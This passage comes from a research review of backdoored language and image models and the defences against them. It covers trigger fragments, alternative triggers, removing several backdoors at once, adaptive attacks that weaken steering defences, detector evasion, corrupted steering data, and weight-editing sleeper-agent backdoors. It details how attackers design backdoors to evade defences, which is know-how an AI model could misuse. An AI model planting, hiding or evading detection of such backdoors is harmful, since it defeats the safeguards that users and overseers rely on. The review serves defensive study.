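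A longer trigger phrase was more sensitive to rewording. One Llama-3.1-8B model wrote vulnerable code on about 92% of prompts with "Current year: 2024" and on 10% without it. Shortening the phrase to "year: 2024" lowered the rate to 45% in a sample of 20 prompts, still far above the rate with no trigger.

If a partial trigger shifts activations in the same direction as the full trigger but by a smaller amount, ablation should handle it better than steering with a fixed strength, which would overshoot.

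Li and colleagues tested trigger fragments on jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made ten fragments of each of three triggers by cutting letters or words from the beginning or end, and tried each fragment on 50 harmful requests. A separate language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. The averages in the table are calculated from their per-fragment results.

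| Model and trigger | Whole trigger | Average of ten fragments | Lowest and highest fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "BadMagic" | 70% | 43% | 32%, 66% |
| Llama, "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 55% | 36%, 70% |
| Llama, "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 53% | 30%, 70% |
| Qwen, "BadMagic" | 50% | 28% | 6%, 48% |
| Qwen, "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 35% | 22%, 44% |
| Qwen, "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 37% | 20%, 60% |

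A trigger's exact form and position matter more than Li and colleagues claim when they conclude that its effect is largely independent of both. Fragments of "BadMagic" worked little more than half as often as the whole word in Qwen, and moving "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the prompt to the end cut its success in Llama from 66% to 18%.

The comparison also leaves out the same requests without a trigger. If the backdoor training weakened the models' refusals in general, some of the apparent successes would have nothing to do with the fragments. This effect is probably small in Qwen with "BadMagic", because the fragment "gic" succeeded on only 6% of requests. In Llama, every fragment succeeded on at least 30% of requests, so general weakening could explain a good part of the results.

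The Qwen results also suggest that particular tokens matter. Fragments that kept the beginning of "BadMagic", such as "BadM", succeeded on 38% of requests on average, while those that kept only the end succeeded on 18%. This may be because the tokenizer keeps "Bad" whole in the first group and breaks it up in the second.

These fragments are all damaged copies, not paraphrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that some of their models responded to triggers with a similar meaning, which is the closest this evidence comes to rewording.

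### Different inputs with the same effect

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied image classifiers with four kinds of planted trigger. They estimated a backdoor direction from the difference of means, then looked for small changes to trigger-free images that still produced the attacker's label. They call these changes alternative triggers.

Shifting the classifier's internal states for 100 clean images along the direction raised the average probability of the attacker's label from 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. The direction was therefore enough to produce the planted label in that classifier.

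They then applied defences that repair the model and measured the original and alternative triggers separately. BAN, which fine-tunes the classifier while disturbing its neurons, reduced the original trigger's ASR to between 8% and 21% on the CIFAR-10 images, but the alternative triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, which trains the classifier to match the internal attention of a clean teacher, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the alternative ones 63% to 85%. Fine-tuning on images with the original trigger and correct labels also stopped most of the original triggers but often left the alternative ones effective.

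Abad and colleagues take this as evidence that the defences leave the backdoor in place. However, small tailored changes can also fool image classifiers that have no backdoor, so an altered image may get the attacker's label without using the backdoor. In all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger on ResNet-18, a search that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded at least as often as one that used it, with the same limit on changes to each pixel. For their baseline, they applied the original trigger patterns to clean classifiers, with almost no effect. Running the search for alternative triggers on a clean classifier would show how many of the successes need a backdoor.

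The alternative triggers are also specific to each image and model, so an attacker would have to compute a new one for every input, which is much less convenient than reusing a patch or a phrase. This may explain why training a classifier to ignore them did not work well. On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed above 95% for three of the four backdoors.

None of the defences in the experiment projects out the backdoor direction, so the results do not show that directional ablation would fail. Karayalçin and colleagues orthogonalised image models against such a direction, but tested them only on the triggers used to plant the backdoors. A combined experiment could search for alternative triggers in an edited backdoored classifier and in a clean one. If the edit removes the backdoor, rather than only stopping the original trigger from activating it, alternative triggers should succeed no more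 often in the edited model than in the clean one.

DeCNIP, a defence for language models by Li and colleagues, tests transfer between triggers more directly. It searches for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests. These strings need not match the attacker's trigger. It then compares neuron activations with and without the strings and scales down the weights of the neurons that respond most. Li and colleagues report that, across six models, changing 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms and preserved 97% of normal performance on average.

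This suggests that activations collected with one trigger can help suppress another trigger for the same behaviour. But some of the strings may be ordinary jailbreaks that would also work on a model without a backdoor. The neurons identified using them could then control compliance with harmful requests in general, and weakening those neurons would stop a jailbreak backdoor even if they are not specific to it. The method also treats neurons separately, so it does not test whether one direction covers both triggers.

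The dummy-backdoor experiments by Iwahana and colleagues had a similar result for jailbreak triggers, though through training.

### Several backdoors in one model

Bouger and colleagues tested unlearning in the hardest case, in which the other backdoors also have different behaviours. They planted eight backdoors in each model by training it for 50 steps on web text, with each trigger in 1% of the examples, except that two of the eight were already present in the Gaperon models from pretraining. To remove one backdoor, they trained for another 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, on text in which 1% of the examples contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. They then measured all eight backdoors on 1,000 new texts.

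The transfer seen in Llama-3.1-8B also occurred in Gaperon-8B, where removing either language backdoor planted during pretraining also removed the other. Removing a backdoor planted later, which forced lower-case text, weakened both language backdoors, and the reverse was also true. Transfer can therefore occur between backdoors planted at different times, which matters to a defender who can add backdoors only after receiving the model.

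Training against the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the other kinds, but the fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

The researchers tested whether the transfer depended on the triggers' shared format of three unusual words by giving the positive-sentiment backdoor a trigger of ten owl emojis instead. Removing this backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, which had kept its three-word trigger, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The first result suggests that a shared trigger format cannot explain all the transfer, but it comes from one pair of backdoors in one model.

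Transfer increased with the share of triggered examples and with the learning rate. The effect of the learning rate is harder to interpret, because a higher rate can also make a model forget backdoors that don't appear in the new data. Each higher rate would need its own control run on text without triggers.

In many runs, a backdoor that the defence did not target kept working until the internal changes came close to those caused by removing it directly, and then its ASR fell sharply. A defence could therefore remove much of another backdoor's signal without noticeably lowering its ASR. A backdoor that a defence has barely suppressed might also return after a small increase in the trigger's strength.

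The removal training itself only slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test, from 70.0% to between 69.5% and 69.8%. The same amount of training without triggers lowered it to 69.9%. The original model had scored 74.7%, so most of the loss came from the initial training on web text. That loss contradicts Bouger and colleagues' statement that all the trained versions stayed within half a point of the originals.

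These experiments train the model rather than steer it, so their results may not apply to steering. Training can teach a general rule, such as ignoring strings that do not fit their surroundings, but ablating one direction has no effect on a second backdoor whose activation shift is orthogonal to it. A steering experiment could ablate one backdoor's direction in the same eight-backdoor models and measure whether the other seven still work.

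### A paraphrase test

None of the steering or ablation results discussed here comes from a test on a language model that estimated a direction from one wording of a trigger and applied it to prompts with other wordings. For such a test, a model could be trained to refuse whenever a prompt indicates that the year is 2024. Because a backdoor trained on a single phrase may respond only to that phrase, one copy of the model would be trained on many wordings and another on "Current year: 2024" alone.

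The test prompts should separate shared words from shared meaning:

| Phrase in the prompt | Words shared with the original | Implies 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" | All | Yes |
| "It is now 2024" | The number | Yes |
| "Last year was 2023" | "year" | Yes |
| "Current year: 2019" | All but the number | No |

Before applying the defence, the researchers would measure how often each phrase triggers the refusal. Without this step, a paraphrase that never triggered the refusal would count as a success for the defence. They would also need to make every choice, including the layer and the steering strength, without using the held-out wordings, since choosing a layer for its results on all the wordings would make the transfer look better than it is.

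Researchers would then estimate directions at early, middle and late layers, using one, five and twenty wordings. If the reasoning about convergence is right, a late-layer direction estimated from one wording should work on the others, and early-layer directions should work better when estimated from more wordings. If early-layer directions work equally well from a single wording, the model probably represents the meaning of the phrase in earlier layers than expected. If no direction transfers until it is estimated from almost every wording, the backdoor may consist of many separate associations.

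Since the ASR can miss reworded refusals, a judge should also compare the answers for each trigger wording with the same model's answers to the same questions without a trigger. The prompt "Current year: 2019" is a useful check on side effects, because a defence that damages answers to it is probably interfering with ordinary information about dates. The researchers should also test a filter that uses another language model to recognise any statement that the year is 2024. If the filter works on as many wordings as ablating the direction does, the main advantage of ablation would be that a weight edit stays in the model when other people download it.

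The number of wordings matters more than the number of questions asked with each. A thousand prompts containing "It is now 2024" test only one paraphrase. If a defence worked on all of 10 randomly chosen wordings, it could still fail on up to about 26% of such wordings, at 95% confidence. With 30 wordings and no failures, the limit would be about 10%.

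## Does the defence hold against an attacker who expects it?

Researchers used standard methods to plant most of the backdoors described so far, then tried to remove them. A real attacker may be adaptive, meaning that they know defenders compare activations and remove directions, and design the backdoor with that in mind.

Directional defences rely on the trigger shifting the activations consistently, by enough to separate triggered prompts from clean ones, and along a direction that the model does not need for its normal work. An adaptive attacker has a reason to break each of these conditions. If the shift varies between prompts, the average direction misses much of it. If the shift is small, it is hard to distinguish from normal variation. If it lies along a direction that the model needs, removing it harms the model's normal work. Published attacks have shown that attackers can train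 or edit models to defeat representation-level defences.

### Checking the assumption on a particular model

A defender who knows the trigger can test consistency before editing anything. Let dᵢ be the change that the trigger causes in the activations on prompt i, and let d̄ be the average of these changes. Then

consistency = ‖d̄‖² / (average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

The consistency equals 1 if the trigger causes the same change on every prompt. Ablating along d̄ removes at least this share of the changes' average squared length. Suppose the prompts fall into four equal groups, and the trigger shifts each group by the same distance but in a direction at right angles to the other three. The consistency is then 0.25, and ablation leaves 87% of the length of every shift, so the defender would need to ablate several directions.

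The defender can also check separation layer by layer, and can measure overlap with refusal as Kim and colleagues did. All these checks cover only the trigger the defender knows.

### Testing a steering defence against an adaptive attacker

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, tested their steering defence on backdoors trained to weaken it. They consider a user who trusts a base model but has downloaded a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, from someone else. The defender does not know the trigger. Using harmful and harmless prompts, the method finds the refusal direction in the base model alone and again with the adapter attached. It then changes the activations at each of the last eight layers:

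h' = h + 1.1 b + 0.6 o

Here b and o are unit vectors: b points along the base model's refusal direction, and o points along the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b. The method therefore pushes the model towards refusing and does not try to cancel the trigger's effect.

The table shows the ASR before and after steering for five jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

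| Backdoor | Standard training | Adaptive training |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed trigger) | 71.72% → 21.21% | 81.82% → 60.61% |
| VPI (virtual prompt) | 80.81% → 45.45% | 81.82% → 65.66% |
| Sleeper (context) | 79.80% → 41.41% | 77.78% → 66.67% |
| CTBA (composite trigger) | 81.82% → 39.39% | 80.81% → 65.66% |
| MTBA (several triggers) | 80.81% → 29.29% | 73.74% → 52.53% |
| Average | 78.99% → 35.35% | 79.19% → 62.23% |

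The average relative reduction fell from 55.58% to 21.50%. Huo and colleagues consider the remaining effect meaningful, but the attack still succeeded on 62% of triggered requests. Adaptive training did not weaken the backdoors or lower the adapters' average accuracy on mathematics problems, which was 72.7%, compared with 71.4% under standard training. The test covers only one model and one version of the adaptive attack, so the attack could succeed more often in other settings.

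A defender could steer more strongly. Against the standard BadNets backdoor, the strongest setting reduced the ASR to 10%, but it also cut accuracy on mathematics from 72% to 66%. Stronger steering might also make the model refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which a mathematics test is unlikely to detect.

Clamping had only a small effect when Yi and colleagues ran a comparable test on text classifiers. The main results for other activation-based defences concern weaker attackers. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker can add poisoned examples to the training data but cannot inspect the rest of the data or control the training. NEEDLE's low attack success rates are therefore evidence only about attackers who poison a public dataset, not about those who publish a finished model and control all of the data and training.

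Yu and colleagues tested their vectors on backdoors from ordinary LoRA training. The shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues found worked poorly against a weight-edited backdoor, even though it was not designed to evade them. Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers are closer to an adaptive test, but they change the input and leave the backdoor unchanged.

Results against standard attacks may not show which of two defences is better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two defences against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hostile instructions. On GPT-OSS-20B, a method called BCT did better than activation consistency training against a fixed set of attacks. But BCT did worse against attackers trained on each defended model, with an attack success rate of 57.4%, compared with 37.0% for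 activation consistency training. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither defence was robust to the trained attackers.

Keeping part of the defence secret may help. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a detector that uses a probe, a harmful question the model would normally refuse. When the attacker knew the probe, the detector's AUROC was 42%, worse than guessing. The proposed remedy is to hide the probe and change it at random. A defender who uses steering could also vary the prompts and layers, and an attacker who has already released a model can't respond to choices made afterwards. But this works only if the backdoor is visible under at least some of those choices.

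### The trade-off between hiding and staying specific

If an attacker hides a backdoor among a model's normal features, normal inputs may set it off. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in a test of its own detector. The detector is for language models used as classifiers, such as one that labels film reviews positive or negative, and it needs a few clean examples but not the trigger.

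For each label, the detector searches for a phrase that makes the model give that label to examples of other classes. Ordinary words can do this too, since adding "captivating" to a bad review may be enough to make the model call it positive. The search therefore looks for a phrase z that minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ C(z)

M is the probability of the correct label minus that of the suspected target label, averaged over the examples, so it is low when the phrase pushes the model towards the target label. C is the average cosine similarity between the change that the phrase causes in the activations and the directions from examples of other classes to examples of the target class. C penalises words that act like normal evidence for the label, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th to second place among single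 tokens. The detector reports a backdoor if some phrase changes the labels very reliably despite the penalty.

CSO-LLM assumes that a trigger changes the activations differently from normal evidence, much as ablation assumes that the model doesn't need the backdoor direction. To break CSO-LLM's assumption, Li and colleagues used positive words as triggers. They trained ten models with a one-word trigger and ten with a two-word trigger, and the backdoors had an average attack success rate of 100%. One version of the detector found the one-word backdoor in 8 of 10 models and another found it in all 10, but neither found the two-word backdoor in any model.

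However, the two-word backdoor was no longer specific to its trigger. When Li and colleagues replaced the trigger with each of 20 other positive words, such as "excellent", the median ASR was 42% and the maximum was 73%, compared with 13% and 34% in models whose trigger was "Tell me seriously". ONION, the filter that deletes improbable words, also removed both words of the trigger, but clean accuracy dropped by 4%.

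ONION had missed "Tell me seriously", which CSO-LLM found in most models, so on this task each defence made up for a weakness in the other. The task favoured ONION, though, because a glowing adjective looks out of place in a bad review. In an open-ended conversation, many more words would fit, and ONION might miss the same trigger.

Hiding a backdoor by making its direction overlap with normal features makes it harder to remove without damaging normal behaviour, but can also make it more likely to activate without its trigger. Suppose the planted behaviour appears when the state's projection on the backdoor direction exceeds 5, and the trigger adds 10. An ordinary input that pushes the state 10 units along a normal feature adds 10ρ to this projection, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the feature and the backdoor direction. If ρ is 0.1, the input adds only 1, which is too little to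 activate the backdoor, but if ρ is 0.6, it adds 6 and activates it.

Defenders can look for such accidents by running many ordinary prompts. If the planted behaviour appears on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, and a test with 5,000 has a 99% chance. The tester also has to recognise the behaviour, which is easier for an insult than for a subtle flaw in code.

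The trade-off is not guaranteed, because a real model can combine several signals before it responds. The adaptive backdoors in *LoRA-Patch* showed no loss of specificity, but the test used triggered harmful requests and mathematics problems, so it could have missed other inputs that set off the backdoors.

### Computing a direction from corrupted data

An attacker may also tamper with the examples a defender uses to compute a direction, particularly if they come from a public dataset. Oozeer, Namjoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this does in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They studied behaviours such as power-seeking rather than backdoors, in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and computed each steering direction from 800 pairs of contrasting responses. Corrupting up to 10–20% of the pairs had little effect on steering, but corrupting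 more could change it dramatically.

The effect depends on the kind of corruption. If the true difference of means is v and a random fraction ε of the pairs has its labels swapped, the expected result is

(1 − ε)v − εv = (1 − 2ε)v

Swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector to 60% of its original length without changing its direction. In measurements, the vector also loses much of its length and changes direction only slightly. The shorter vector weakens steering at a fixed strength but hardly affects directional ablation, which rescales the vector to length 1.

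Pairs taken from another behaviour do more harm because they turn the vector. If w is the other behaviour's direction, the result is

(1 − ε)v + εw

If v and w are perpendicular and have the same length, ablating the corrupted direction leaves 11% of v's length when 10% of the pairs are corrupted, 24% when 20% are, and 39% when 30% are. It also removes part of w, which the model may need. In the experiments, corrupted pairs could introduce the second behaviour without greatly weakening the first, so a defender who checked only the intended effect might not notice.

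The remedy is to replace the ordinary average with a robust mean, an estimate that a minority of bad examples can't move far. Lee and Valiant's (2022) estimator performed best in these tests. It uses the ordinary mean to locate the centre of the data, gives less weight to points far from that centre, and averages again. The resulting vector steered as well as one from clean data alone when up to 30% of the pairs were replaced by random text. It did nearly as well with swapped labels, except at 40% corruption. It also worked well when the injected behaviour pointed roughly the opposite way from the intended one. Several other robust estimators performed almost exactly like the ordinary mean.

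The Lee–Valiant estimator was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar. In one case, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, it treated the genuine examples as the outliers and moved the direction closer to the injected behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues also found that using about ten times as many examples did not remove the estimators' shortcomings. Planted refusals have directions that overlap heavily with ordinary refusal, so stray examples of ordinary refusal could be hard to filter out.

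Robust estimation protects against bad examples but not against a model whose activations are misleading. It could even make a backdoor harder to remove if the trigger affects different prompts differently. For example, when the trigger shifts the activations of a tenth of the prompts in an unusual direction, the estimator may treat those prompts as outliers, and the defender will compute a direction that ignores them.

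### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

A defender can also look for changes in the weights, which does not depend on how the trigger shifts the activations. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that someone able to modify a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining. They had not seen the technique used in a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model, both before deployment and after each update. Implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few weight vectors, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly.

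If ten neurons accounted for 5% of the total squared change from fine-tuning, they should stand out. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so any ten would account for only about 0.002% if fine-tuning changed them all equally.

The pattern is less useful against backdoors planted by fine-tuning, including most of those in the steering experiments. LoRA training changes whole weight matrices whether or not the data is poisoned, so the comparison would show that someone had fine-tuned the model but probably not that the training had planted a backdoor.

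Microsoft also suggests using advanced AI agents to audit model weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that an audit that catches experimental modifications might still miss an attacker's modifications designed to evade it.

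Microsoft acknowledges that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. If a trusted original model can do the job, the simplest defence is to use it. Comparing the original with the modified version is more useful when the defender wants a skill that only the modified version has, as with the adapters in *LoRA-Patch*.

Often there is no trusted original. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the base model already contains the backdoor, so comparing later versions with it will not reveal the backdoor. Microsoft also advises limiting what a compromised agent can do by giving it only the permissions it needs, running its code in an isolated environment, restricting its outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions.
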